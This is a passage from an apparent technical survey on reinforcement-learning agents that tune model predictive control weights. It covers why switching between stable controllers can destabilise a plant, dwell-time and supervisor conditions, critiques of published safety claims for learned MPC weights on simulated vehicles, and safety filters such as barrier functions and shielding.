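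The agent in this example does not need to learn or have a memory. It could follow a fixed rule that sets $q=10{,}000$ when the object is at rest or approaching the target at less than 7.07 metres per second for each metre of distance, and $q=1$ otherwise. A frozen network could closely approximate this rule. Both weights are positive and bounded, so requiring only that they have some upper and lower bounds, as in weights-varying MPC, does not exclude this rule.

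The optimal cost from each state explains how two stable controllers can produce this result. For weight $q$, it is

$$V_q(x,v)=\sqrt2\,q^{3/4}x^2+2\sqrt q\,xv+\sqrt2\,q^{1/4}v^2 .$$

This is a Lyapunov function for the controller with the same weight, but not for the other one.

| Time | Position | Velocity | $V_{10{,}000}$ | $V_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, change to $q=10{,}000$ | 1 | 0 | 1,414 | 1.41 |
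| 0.111 s, change to $q=1$ | 0.64 | −4.56 | 294 | 24.1 |
| 1.378 s, change to $q=10{,}000$ | −1.69 | 0 | 4,016 | 4.02 |

While $q=10{,}000$ is active, $V_{10{,}000}$ falls as it should, but $V_1$ rises from 1.41 to 24.1. While $q=1$ is active, $V_1$ falls, but $V_{10{,}000}$ rises above its starting value. Each controller reduces its own cost but increases the other's by more than the other controller had reduced it.

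Researchers on switched systems, which change between several sets of dynamics, have long known that switching between stable systems can cause instability. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* (2005) gives examples with only two stable linear components. Peet notes in *Lecture 20* that well-chosen switching can also stabilise two unstable systems. Varying the weights can therefore improve or harm stability, and testing each setting on its own cannot show which will happen.

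### Why the constraints can still hold

Suppose both controllers also enforce the same hard limits on position, speed and input, using the same model and the same invariant terminal set. They then differ only in their cost functions, so the object never exceeds its limits.

Yet the object does not settle. Close to the target, no constraint affects the plan, so the alternating rule multiplies a small deviation by 1.69 each round. A deviation of one centimetre would grow to about a metre in nine rounds if the limits were wide enough. Eventually the limits would restrict the plans and stop the growth, but the object would keep moving between them. The controller would keep its safety guarantee, in the strict sense of respecting constraints, but lose stability.

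### What the stability theorems assume

Gros and Zanon prove in Theorem 5 that a changing MPC can be stable if the changes die out. Each set of parameters must define a feasible and stable controller, and every update must meet the feasibility condition. In addition, there must be final parameters $\theta^\star$ that the updates approach at a steady rate:

$$\|\theta_{p+1}-\theta^\star\|\le r\,\|\theta_p-\theta^\star\|,\qquad r<1 .$$

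The optimal cost must also change at most in proportion to the parameters, so that for some constant $a$

$$|V_{\theta_{p+1}}(x)-V_{\theta_p}(x)|\le a\,\|\theta_{p+1}-\theta_p\| .$$

The proof adds the distance still to be learned to the optimal cost:

$$W=V_{\theta_p}(x)+\zeta\,\|\theta_p-\theta^\star\| .$$

An update can raise the first term by at most $a(1+r)\|\theta_p-\theta^\star\|$, and it lowers the second by at least $\zeta(1-r)\|\theta_p-\theta^\star\|$. Choosing

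$$\zeta\ge a\,\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

therefore prevents $W$ from rising at an update, and between updates it falls because the current controller is stable. With disturbances, it falls until the state reaches a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the disturbances. The updates can be as frequent as every time step, although they may temporarily drive the state away from the target.

Gros and Zanon checked this in a simulation with two states and a horizon of 50 steps. The optimal cost rose at some of the early updates, while $W$ with $\zeta=0.1$ kept falling. Backtracking never rejected or shortened an update. They calculated $W$ using the average of the parameters over the last 100 learning rounds as $\theta^\star$, so they could run the check only after learning had finished. They caution that real learning algorithms use noisy data and meet the convergence assumption only approximately,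 as the amount of data grows.

A frozen agent that keeps switching parameters does not meet this condition. If it alternates between two different settings, both the switch and the switch back would have to bring the parameters closer to $\theta^\star$, which is impossible. Training the agent for longer does not help, because in weights-varying MPC, learning adjusts a network that keeps changing the weights even when frozen. In the theorem, learning adjusts the MPC's parameters directly, so they stop changing when learning converges.

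Theorem 6 drops the convergence assumption and reaches a weaker conclusion. It treats the distance between the current parameters and $\theta^\star$ as a disturbance. The system is input-to-state stable if the optimal cost rises by at most $\beta(\|\theta_p-\theta^\star\|)$ at an update, where $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0)=0$. This means the state ends up within a distance of the target that depends on the size of the disturbances. When the parameters stop changing, their contribution disappears.

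For an agent that never stops switching, that contribution remains, and the assumption may also fail. In the alternating example, changing from $q=1$ to $q=10{,}000$ while the object is at rest multiplies the optimal cost by 1,000. This jump grows with the square of the distance, so no limit that depends only on the parameters can cover it at every distance. Hard constraints on the state would make a limit possible, but it could be so large that the theorem guarantees only that the object is somewhere within those constraints.

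### Waiting between changes

An obvious remedy is to let each controller run long enough to undo any initial growth. The minimum time between changes is the dwell time. Zhao, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems*, give an explicit condition for linear systems without active constraints. Suppose that $n$ steps under controller $m$ can multiply the size of the state by at most $\rho_m\lambda_m^{\,n}$, with $\lambda_m<1$. The factor $\rho_m$ allows for a temporary increase. A dwell time of $\tau_m$ steps is sufficient if

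$$\rho_m\lambda_m^{\,\tau_m}<1 ,$$

because the state is then smaller at the end of every interval than at the beginning.

If the size of the state of the object on the line is measured by $\sqrt{x^2+v^2}$, the continuous-time version of the condition gives dwell times of 0.38 seconds for $q=10{,}000$ and 1.25 seconds for $q=1$. The agent in the example kept the low weight long enough but switched away from the high one after 0.111 seconds, when the object had almost reached its greatest speed. An agent that changes the weights at every sampling instant, as the one built by Zarrouki and colleagues can, violates any dwell time longer than one sampling interval. They mention that the training objective may penalise rapid weight changes, which discourages them but does not prevent them.

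Some designs limit only the average rate of change. With an average dwell time of $\tau_a$, an interval of length $T$ may contain up to $N_0+T/\tau_a$ changes, where $N_0$ is a fixed allowance for short bursts. This suits an agent that normally keeps the weights fixed but has to react quickly at a bend. However, a value that ensures stability as a minimum dwell time may not ensure it as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample.

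Waiting can also preserve feasibility. Zhao and colleagues consider a plant whose dynamics change without warning, so the controller cannot postpone a change as it can postpone an agent's request. After each change, their MPC starts with a long horizon and shortens it one step at a time. Before the next change can occur, the plan must bring the state into a set from which every possible controller has a feasible plan. In their simulation with two modes, a dwell time of two steps was enough, with horizons between five and seven steps. They prove feasibility and stability for the case without disturbances and leave a full analysis with disturbances to future work.

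### One Lyapunov function for every setting

If a single function decreases under every controller, the system can switch between them in any pattern without waiting, because the function keeps decreasing whichever one is active. *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, a textbook chapter, calls the assumption of arbitrary switching conservative, but notes that stability under this assumption leaves designers free to choose the switching logic for performance alone. If an agent made the switching decisions instead, it would inherit that stability.

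Such a function can't exist for the weights 1 and 10,000, because the object diverges. But it does exist for a narrower range. For every $q$ between 1 and 100, the function

$$V=3x^2+2xv+v^2$$

falls at all times under the corresponding controller, unless the object is already at rest at the target. An agent confined to this range can therefore change the weight as often as it likes. For this plant, functions of this quadratic form work for any range whose largest weight is less than about 194 times its smallest. This calculation assumes that no constraint affects the input. With active limits, the MPC no longer follows the linear rule, and engineers would have to check the function again.

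Bounds on the weights can thus ensure stability if engineers derive them from such a test, but not if they only keep the solver well behaved. The test gets harder as the number of states and weights grows, and the range of weights it allows may be too narrow for the agent to be useful.

### A supervisor that can refuse a change

Niepötter, Grimm and Cunis (2025), in *Novel Multi-objective Switched Model Predictive Control with Feasibility and Stability Guarantees*, run several MPCs in parallel and let a supervisor choose which one controls the plant. Their stability condition compares the optimal cost of a controller at successive moments when the supervisor activates it. If the supervisor activated controller $i$ at state $x_{\text{old}}$ and wants to activate it again at $x_{\text{new}}$, it must check that

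$$V_i(x_{\text{new}})-V_i(x_{\text{old}})\le -W_i(x_{\text{old}}),$$

where $W_i$ is a function that the designer chooses and that is positive away from the target. In the alternating example, $V_{10{,}000}$ was 1,414 at the first activation and would be 4,016 at the second. The supervisor would refuse the change, and the object would continue to settle under $q=1$.

To preserve feasibility, each MPC must also satisfy the constraints of all the others from the next step onwards, so that whichever controller the supervisor then selects has a feasible plan. This requires terminal sets that remain invariant under the other controllers' terminal feedback rules, and the paper leaves computing them to future work. The guarantee also requires the plant to follow the model exactly.

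Niepötter and colleagues acknowledge that any real control system will have disturbances, and that their condition may then be too strict to permit useful switching. They therefore offer a second version, which allows a cost increase that depends on the disturbance. This version assumes that the plant is stable without control and that the supervisor knows the current disturbance. Its MPC problem always has a solution because the plan may start from a state other than the measured one, at a penalty. The hard limits then apply to the planned path, which the plant may not be on, so feasibility no longer shows that the plant itself respects them. If the designer also treats the mismatch caused by switching as a disturbance, and switching never ends, Niepötter and colleagues expect the state only to stay near the target.

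They tested both versions on a simulated aircraft recovering from a disturbed position. The supervisor switched between an MPC that penalised deviations strongly and another that penalised control effort, to minimise the deviation in the aircraft's energy. Switching reduced the total deviation over five seconds by about 4%, from 3.79 megajoules with the better controller alone to 3.65. With random disturbances to the elevator, the reduction was about 2%, from 4.23 to 4.15, but this test assumed perfect knowledge of the disturbance.

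The condition suits a supervisor with a short list of controllers better than an agent that can output any weights within a range. Such an agent may never choose exactly the same weights twice. The supervisor would then have no earlier activation to compare with, so it would never reject a change. The toy car that stopped 0.4 metres from its line, for example, used a new steering weight at every step. To apply the theorem, engineers would have to restrict the agent to a finite set of settings.

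### Limits that do not depend on a menu

Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, allow any number of new controllers but tie each change to the size of the state. They work with neural-network controllers rather than MPC, on a plant that is already stable or has a stabilising controller underneath. The gain of a system limits how much larger its output can be than its input, measured over the whole run. If the plant has gain $\gamma_F$ and the new controller has gain $\gamma_i$, the software may make the $i$-th change at state $x$ only if

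$$\gamma_F(\gamma_i+1)\,|x|\le r_i .$$

For the state to settle once the disturbances die out, the squares of the numbers $r_i$, for example, must have a finite sum. With $\gamma_F=2$, $\gamma_i=4$ and $r_i$ equal to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, the state may be at most 0.1 at the first change, 0.05 at the second and 0.025 at the third. If the state exceeds the limit, the software keeps the old controller or looks for a gentler one.

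The rule needs no minimum dwell time, and the new controller need not be optimal, so the software can stop its search early. But because the budgets tend to zero, the rule will eventually allow no more changes if wind keeps pushing the plant away from its target. This is a serious restriction for an agent meant to respond to changing conditions for as long as the machine runs.

An MPC can avoid this problem by keeping a suitable fixed reference cost alongside the agent's cost. The solver could then minimise whatever cost the agent chooses, while an additional constraint makes the reference cost satisfy the conditions that Rawlings and colleagues set for imperfect solvers. Without disturbances, the reference cost would fall at every step for any sequence of weights. The agent would lose some freedom, because the constraint would exclude any plan with a higher reference cost than the shifted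 plan, even one that would earn a higher reward.

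## What do the experiments with learned MPC weights show?

Experiments on weights-varying MPC restrict the weights that the agent can choose, which is a simpler precaution than a supervisor or a shared Lyapunov function. Zarrouki and colleagues compare four versions. A network from 2021 chose weights within fixed bounds, one from 2024 chose from a finite list, and one from early 2026 had no upper bounds. Their own network, from September 2026, has fixed bounds again. The finite list is the strictest of these restrictions, and its designers make the strongest safety claim.

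### A catalogue of tested weights

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024) simulated a Volkswagen T7 van following a racing line at up to 37.5 m/s. They first used Bayesian optimisation to find good constant settings for the MPC. Each setting consists of seven numbers: three weights on errors in position, heading and speed, two on steering rate and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and two slack penalties, one linear and one squared. The search tried 50 random settings and then 400 more.

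Each candidate received separate scores for the van's largest distance from the line and its typical speed error. To pass two feasibility tests, the van also had to stay within the MPC's constraints, such as the limit on combined braking and cornering, and within a set maximum distance from the line. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is, estimated each candidate's chance of passing from earlier passes and failures, including crashes. These estimates steered the search away from candidates likely to fail.

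The software scored each candidate separately on straights and bends, and rejected any that failed on either. It kept the Pareto-optimal ones among the rest, meaning those that no other candidate beat on one score without doing worse on the other. Many of these were nearly identical, so a clustering algorithm reduced their number. The final catalogue has 26 weight sets: 11 for straights, 11 for bends and 4 compromises.

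The agent picks one of these sets every 1.6 seconds, and the MPC uses it for the next 80 solves. It observes the van's speed, its recent tracking errors, and the speed and turning rate that the racing line requires over the next three seconds. The agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each training update can change the policy. The reward is highest when both the distance from the line and the speed error are zero, because an agent rewarded only for staying close to the line could get a perfect score by standing still. Training took about three hours on 16 parallel simulations of two racetracks, Monteblanco and Modena.

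On the Monteblanco track, the trained agent combined the strengths of different weight sets. Of the constant sets, the one that stayed closest to the line tracked speed worst, and the one that tracked speed best strayed furthest from the line. The agent stayed roughly as close to the line as the first set, and its largest speed error was roughly the same as the second's. It mostly chose the sets for straights on long straights, then switched to compromise sets and finally to the sets for bends as the track curved.

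On the Las Vegas Motor Speedway, which neither the optimisation nor the training had used, the agent also found a better compromise than any constant set of weights. An agent trained only on that track did slightly better. These results are good evidence that changing the weights can improve tracking, at least in simulation.

### Does an untrained agent guarantee safety?

Zarrouki and colleagues conclude that "even an untrained RL agent guarantees a safe and optimal performance". They argue that the agent cannot choose dangerous weights, because it can only pick from a catalogue of sets that each work on the whole track. A poor choice should therefore reduce accuracy somewhat but not compromise safety. In their simulation, the controller tracked the line about as well with an untrained agent as with a human expert's settings or a compromise set from the catalogue. An agent exploring a continuous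 range can try weights that would fail even if held fixed, and the catalogue removes that danger.

But the optimisation tested each set alone, and the paper describes the sets as valid "for an MPC with static weights". Alternating between two stable controllers can still make a system diverge. The 1.6-second dwell time between choices helps, but the paper does not establish whether it is long enough for this van. PPO's limit on policy updates does not prevent the network from jumping from any set to any other while driving.

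A 110-second run contains about 69 choices of set, so at most about 68 changes. With 26 sets, there are $26\times 25=650$ possible changes from one set to another, so one run can cover only about a tenth of them. The untrained agent probably covered far fewer, because its random initial network used only part of the catalogue. If it used five sets, for example, it could make only 20 different changes. The effect of a change also depends on when it happens, and switching to a set for straights is presumably riskier in the middle of a bend.

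A count of constraint violations during training would be much better evidence than a run by an untrained agent, but the paper does not give one. Training had 1.5 million steps. If each step was one choice of weights, which fits the reported computing time, the agent drove for about 28 days of simulated time. It very probably made all 650 changes many times, in many different states.

The catalogue may even contain sets that nobody tested. The clustering algorithm adds the centre of each cluster to the catalogue. If that centre is an average of several tested sets, it is a new set and could fail even if all the tested ones passed. The paper does not mention testing the centres.

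### What the van's constraints cover

The MPC problem comes from *A Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with an Uncertainty Propagation Horizon* (Zarrouki, Wang and Betz, 2023), which describes a controller for the same van. It limits the steering angle, the steering rate and the combined acceleration:

$$\left(\frac{a_{\text{lon}}}{a_{x,\max}}\right)^2+\left(\frac{a_{\text{lat}}}{a_{y,\max}}\right)^2\le 1 .$$

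Here $a_{\text{lon}}$ is the acceleration along the van's direction of travel and $a_{\text{lat}}$ is the sideways acceleration. At high speed, the van may brake at up to 3.5 m/s² or corner at up to 5.9 m/s². If it brakes at 2.8 m/s², 80% of the braking limit, it may use only 60% of its cornering limit.

None of these constraints describes the edge of the road. Only the optimisation's second feasibility test checks the distance from the line, and it does so for constant weights.

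The catalogue version also softens the MPC's constraints, and the agent changes the slack penalties along with the weights. As the threshold for slack penalties showed, switching sets can lower the penalty for breaking a limit. This matters because the racing line uses the van's full permitted speed and acceleration, which leaves little margin.

Sensor noise can cause constraint violations even without an agent. In the 2023 study, Zarrouki and colleagues tuned constant weights by Bayesian optimisation and then added noise to the measured state, with a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s in forward speed and 0.1 metres in position. They report that the ordinary MPC "frequently violates system constraints" with this noise. It strayed up to 1.28 metres from the line. A version that allowed for the noise had no such violations and strayed at most 0.78 metres. The catalogue experiment used the ordinary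 MPC, and its description mentions no added noise.

### Continuous weights on racing cars

The September 2026 experiment replaced the catalogue with seven continuous weights. The agent chooses new values every 0.02 seconds, or 6,750 times in a 135-second run, and it no longer changes any slack penalties. Zarrouki and colleagues based each car's bounds on their experience tuning constant weights. They report no test of the whole permitted range, which includes 128 combinations of extreme values if every weight can be at its lower or upper bound.

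The experiments simulated two full-size autonomous racing cars, a Dallara AV-24 at Monza and a Super Formula EAV-24 at Yas Marina, at speeds above 80 m/s. The simulated cars were deliberately different from the MPC's model, which makes the test more demanding than one in which the two match. The simulator calculated forces at each wheel, included the loss of cornering grip when a tyre also brakes or accelerates, and limited how fast the actuators could respond. The MPC's model combined the wheels on each axle, ignored that loss of grip, and simplified the actuators and aerodynamics.

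The main innovation speeds up training. The solver can calculate how its plan would change if a weight changed slightly, and therefore whether the predicted tracking would improve. The software uses this information to guide PPO, while the reward still comes from how the simulated car drives. At Yas Marina, two of the four guided methods matched ordinary PPO's best average result with 70.6% fewer training samples. At Monza, the largest reduction was 60%. These results don't show whether the trained agent is safe.

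Zarrouki and colleagues report some physical measurements from a 120-second run at Monza. The best guided method is the one with the highest total reward in that run.

| Weights chosen by | Largest distance from the line | Highest steering rate | Highest jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, constant | 1.50 m | 0.41 rad/s | 16 m/s³ |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.38 m | 0.35 rad/s | 27 m/s³ |
| Best guided method | 0.33 m | 0.34 rad/s | 43 m/s³ |

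All three stayed within the steering-rate limit of 0.429 rad/s. The agents kept the car much closer to the line than the expert's weights did, but accelerated and braked more abruptly. The paper does not report how often the car exceeded the grip limit, how often it left the track, or how often the solver failed. The software must have detected the last two, because it ended an episode when the car left the track or the solver failed repeatedly.

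The agents also transferred to two simulated tracks they had not seen, Laguna Seca and Suzuka, where they again performed much better than an agent trained only on the solver's predictions. But Zarrouki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically vary the type or size of the model error, and that the solver's guidance may mislead the agent if the model is very wrong. They trained the agents only in simulation because exploring near the limits of a full-size race car is "unsafe and costly". If every choice within the bounds inherited a safety guarantee, they would not have needed to avoid the real car for safety reasons.

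### Agents that choose how cautious to be

Zarrouki, Wang and Betz (2023), in *Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Look-ahead Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent change the van's safety margin directly. Their controller is a stochastic MPC, which limits the probability of a violation. If $h$ is the left-hand side of the acceleration limit, the controller requires

$$\mathbb{E}[h]+\kappa\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[h]}\le 1,\qquad \kappa=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

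where $p$ is the permitted probability of violation. The agent chooses $\kappa$ between 0 and 2. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\kappa^2}.$$

Even the most cautious choice, $\kappa=2$, therefore guarantees only that the probability of a violation is at most 20%. With the default of 0.42, the bound is 85%, and with $\kappa=0$ it is 100%, which is no guarantee. The true probability may be much lower, because the bound has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance. But the agent controls the strength of the guarantee through $\kappa$, and after training it reduced $\kappa$ to the minimum before bends to track the line more closely.

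The agent also chooses how far ahead the MPC accounts for growing uncertainty. Beyond that point, the plan only has to meet the original limit, without a safety margin. Under strong disturbances, an MPC with constant settings sometimes had no solution, but it always had one when an agent adjusted this period. Adjusting only $\kappa$ did not prevent the failures. Feasibility thus improved partly because the later part of the plan had no safety margins, so the improvement does not show that the van became safer.

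The reward favours this trade because the agent receives $-1$ if the MPC has no solution, 0 if the van violates a constraint, and up to 1 for accurate tracking without a violation. The agent therefore learns to prefer a violation to an infeasible problem. With control of both parameters, the agent reduced the largest distance from the line by about 19% when the MPC had the correct noise levels and by 29% when it did not. Zarrouki and colleagues say the agent complied with the acceleration limit about as well as the constant settings did, but they do not give a count of violations.

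In 2021, Bøhn, Moe and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the MPC's prediction horizon. According to Zarrouki and colleagues, they wanted to reduce computation. A 2023 paper extended the method to other settings. An agent rewarded for saving computing time will tend to choose short horizons, so it needs a lower limit on the horizon, as the braking car example showed.

### Learning which parameters are safe

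The catalogue fixes its list of acceptable settings before the agent starts learning. *Learning safety in model-based reinforcement learning using MPC and Gaussian processes* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2023) instead estimates which settings are safe as the agent learns. A simulated drone has to fly to a target in wind without breaking limits on its state and inputs. The learning algorithm adjusts three MPC parameters: the strength of gravity in the model, the effect of the vertical thruster, and a safety margin.

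The parameters stay constant during each flight. Afterwards, the software records the largest violation of each constraint, with a negative value if the drone stayed within the limit. A Gaussian process for each constraint then predicts this value for new parameters $\theta$, with mean $\mu(\theta)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(\theta)$. The algorithm accepts an update only if, for every constraint,

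$$\mu(\theta)+\Phi^{-1}(\beta)\,\sigma(\theta)\le 0 ,$$

where $\beta$ is the required probability of safety and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts it into a number of standard deviations. For the target of $\beta=0.9$, that number is about 1.28. If the predicted value is $-0.1$, the algorithm accepts the parameters when the standard deviation is 0.05 but rejects them when it is 0.1.

Airaldi and colleagues tested two versions of a learning algorithm with a safety check, one starting without any data and the other with data from five earlier flights. They ran 100 simulations of 50 flights for each method. Compared with the same algorithm without the check, the two versions reduced the number of flights with a violation by 57% and 64%, and both learned faster. Many flights still broke a constraint, so the method does not rule out violations.

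The 90% target applies to each constraint separately. If ten constraints each held independently with a probability of 0.9, all ten would hold only 35% of the time. When no update meets the target, the algorithm lowers $\beta$ until one does. It did this most often at the start of learning, when the predictions were poor. Airaldi and colleagues acknowledge that lowering $\beta$ trades safety for feasibility and suggest, as a backup, starting from parameters known to be safe.

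Their method assumes that the parameters alone determine whether a flight is safe. They point out that this is generally false, because the starting point and target also matter, and they make the assumption more reasonable by repeating the same task. The catalogue's feasibility model also predicts the result of driving with one constant setting. That matches how the drone's controller operates, since its parameters change only between flights. The van's agent changes them during a run, so the outcome depends on the whole sequence of settings, which the model does not take as input.

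### Violations and missing counts

The last column of the table contains only results reported for the constraints themselves.

| Experiment | What the agent sets | Basis for the safety claim | Test setting | Violations reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zarrouki and colleagues, 2023 | Strength of the margin and how far ahead it applies | Probability bound that the agent can loosen | Simulated van with noise, three tracks | No count |
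| Zarrouki and colleagues, 2024 | One of 26 sets, including slack penalties | Feasibility tests with constant weights | Simulated van, three tracks | No count |
| Zarrouki and colleagues, 2026 | Seven weights within bounds | Bounded weights and unchanged MPC constraints, without a proof | Two simulated racing cars with model error | Steering rate within its limit at Monza, no count for other limits |
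| Airaldi and colleagues | Two model coefficients and a margin, between flights | Estimated probability for each constraint | Simulated drone in wind | 57% and 64% fewer unsafe flights |

None of these experiments establishes inheritance. Despite the risks, Kostelac and colleagues consider the approach suitable for safety-critical uses if it has additional safeguards, such as Lyapunov conditions, limits on abrupt parameter changes and constraints that adapt to uncertainty.

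### Could a simple rule do the same?

Changing the weights can help even without learning. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (Gadgil and Tomar, 2026) used a fixed rule to calculate the weights on position and heading errors from the sharpest bend ahead. The rule keeps the weights within bounds and changes them gradually. It also lowers the target speed for bends and slopes. In a driving simulator, the car strayed at most 1.57 metres from its path, compared with 3.24 metres under constant weights and a constant target speed. Some of that improvement probably came from driving more slowly, since the average speed fell from 20.1 to 18.2 m/s.

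The catalogue experiment compared its agent with constant sets and an expert's settings, but not with a rule of this kind. An obvious rule would use one set on straights and another in bends, roughly as the trained agent learned to do. It would have only two changes of set instead of 650, so engineers could examine both in detail, and a minimum time between changes would be much easier to justify. The agent would have to track the line clearly better than this rule to be worth the extra difficulty of showing that it is safe.

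## Does a safety filter make the agent's choices harmless?

A catalogue or a fixed rule makes an agent easier to check by leaving it fewer choices. A safety filter lets the agent propose any input and checks each proposal before it reaches the plant. The predictive safety filter is the version closest to MPC. When the agent proposes an input $a$, the filter searches for a plan that begins as close to $a$ as possible, respects every constraint and ends in a terminal set:

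$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0-a\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x,\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in\mathbb{X},\quad u_i\in\mathbb{U},\quad x_N\in\mathbb{X}_f .$$

The filter sends $u_0$ to the plant and repeats the search at the next step. The later inputs form a backup plan, which shows that the plant can still reach safety after $u_0$. They don't appear in the cost, so if a plan can begin with the proposal $a$, the lowest cost is zero and the filter passes $a$ unchanged.

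Suppose the agent of the braking car always proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The filter works in steps of half a second and uses the stopping-distance condition as its terminal set. At 10 m/s and 40 metres from the wall, accelerating for half a second and then stopping would take 17.4 metres, so the filter allows the proposal. At the same speed but 12 metres from the wall, the proposal would leave too little room to stop, so the filter applies the nearest input that leaves enough, which is braking at 2.85 m/s². From then on the car needs its full 5 m/s² of braking, whatever the agent proposes, and it comes to rest right at the wall. Because the filter changes each proposal as little as possible, the car brakes late and hard.

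The proposal $a$ appears only in the cost, like the weights in a weights-varying MPC, so the shifted-plan proof applies unchanged, even if the agent is untrained, badly trained or hostile. Krasowski and colleagues describe a fallback for steps where the solver finds no solution, in which the controller follows the previous plan until it reaches the terminal set or the problem becomes solvable again.

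If obstacles move, the terminal set may have to change with time, because a stationary car won't hit a wall but could still be hit by a lorry. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to include such a set and keep the proof.

### Other ways to describe the safe states

A predictive filter treats a state as safe if the solver finds a plan from it. This avoids computing the set of safe states explicitly, but requires an optimisation at every step. How conservative the filter is depends on the horizon and the size of the terminal set. Other filters do more of the computation in advance.

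A control barrier function $h$ is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. In discrete time, the filter accepts an input only if

$$h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1 .$$

If $h$ is nonnegative now, it will also be nonnegative at the next step. For the toy car near one edge of the road, $h=1-e$ is the distance to that edge, and the condition becomes $u\le\gamma(1-e)$. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the filter more restrictive. When the car is $e=0.8$ metres from the line, it may move outwards by up to 0.2 metres with $\gamma=1$, 0.1 with $\gamma=0.5$ and 0.02 with $\gamma=0.1$.

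Checking this condition takes little computation because it looks only one step ahead. Finding a suitable $h$ is harder. For the braking car, the distance to the wall is unsuitable because it ignores speed. With $\gamma=0.5$ and steps of a tenth of a second, the condition lets a car that starts 20 metres away keep driving at 10 m/s until it is one metre from the wall, where no braking force satisfies the condition. In the master's thesis *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, Dzhumageldyev (2025) warns that one-step filters are short-sighted in this way and may become infeasible when the input has limits. A barrier function that includes the stopping distance would work for the car, but the corresponding formula for complicated plants may be unknown.

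Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set by working backwards from failure to find every state from which the worst assumed disturbance can force a violation, whatever the controller does. All remaining states are safe, so this method gives the largest safe set for that disturbance, and the filter has to act only at its boundary. For the braking car, the stopping-distance formula describes this set, but for most plants a computer has to work through a grid of states. With 100 points per state variable, a plant with four variables needs 100 million points, and a drone with twelve needs $10^{24}$. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four variables.

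Shielding comes from the formal verification of software and suits plants with few discrete states. Engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic, which can express requirements about sequences, such as closing a valve within three steps of an alarm. Software combines the rules with a model of the plant and works out which actions could lead to a breach. In one design that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. The time needed to build the shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states.

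To shield the toy car, an engineer would have to divide the road into cells. If one cell runs from 0.5 to 1 metre, the shield must treat a car at 0.55 metres the same as one at the edge, so it has to forbid every outward move for both. A shield with smaller cells would be less restrictive but would take more computation to build.

### What a filter fixes and what it leaves open

An agent that sets MPC parameters may be able to shorten the horizon, alter the model, lower a slack penalty or move the terminal set, none of which an agent behind a fixed filter can do. Engineers can also combine the two designs by placing a filter with hard constraints after a weights-varying MPC. The filter's constraints then hold even when the agent lowers the MPC's slack penalties, as the van's agent could.

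The filter relies on the same assumptions about the plant, the solver and the choice of constraints as any other MPC. It also does not ensure stability, because its cost measures how far the input is from the agent's latest proposal, not how far the state is from a target. Suppose the agent of the doubling plant $x^+=2x+u$ always proposes $u=1$. From a deviation of 0.1, that input would take the state to 1.2, so the filter reduces it to 0.8 and the state lands on the limit of 1. The state then stays there, as it did under the badly chosen MPC weights.

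### How a filter changes what the agent learns

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways for the learning algorithm to record an input that the filter changed during training. Suppose the toy car is at 0.8 metres, the agent proposes a shift of 0.3 and the filter reduces it to 0.2. The algorithm can record the 0.3 with the reward that followed, record the 0.3 with a penalty subtracted from that reward, record the 0.2 that the car carried out, or record both the penalised 0.3 and the 0.2.

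Recording the proposal treats the filter as part of the plant, which is consistent as long as the filter stays in place. But every proposal from 0.2 to 0.3 has the same result, so the agent has no reason to prefer a safe one. If engineers later removed the filter, the car could leave the road. Recording the executed input credits the right action, but algorithms such as PPO assume that recorded actions came from their own policy, and this one came from the filter. Krasowski and colleagues report a finding by Gros and colleagues that the right approach depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, needs no correction if it records proposals. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, have to account for the filter in the gradient.

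A filter also changes which inputs the agent tries. If the toy car's agent explores evenly between $-0.3$ and $0.3$, a sixth of its proposals at 0.8 metres exceed 0.2. The filter changes all of them to exactly 0.2, which takes the car to the edge of the road. There, the filter changes the half of the proposals that point outwards to zero, so the car stays at the edge half the time. The agent therefore gets a disproportionate share of its experience at the edge.

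Krasowski and colleagues tested these effects on a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. They computed an invariant set for a bounded disturbance and drew the disturbances from that bound, so the safety guarantee covered every disturbance in the simulation. The filtered agents never broke a constraint, while the unfiltered ones still broke them after learning had settled. Replacing an unsafe proposal with a random safe input gave a higher average reward than choosing the nearest safe input. Random replacements may help because they spread exploration across the safe range.

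Subtracting a penalty whenever the filter intervened gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. Agents trained this way also outperformed the average unfiltered agent. A filter therefore need not slow learning, at least on a small benchmark with a good safe set.

### Chattering

Some filters hand control to a backup policy when a proposal is unsafe. Suppose the toy car is at 0.6 metres, its agent always proposes $+0.3$ and the backup always steers back by 0.3. The first proposal is safe and takes the car to 0.9. The next would take it to 1.2, which is unsafe, so the backup returns it to 0.6, and the cycle repeats. The car never leaves the road, but its steering reverses at every step. These reversals, called chattering, wear out actuators and may excite vibrations that the model leaves out.

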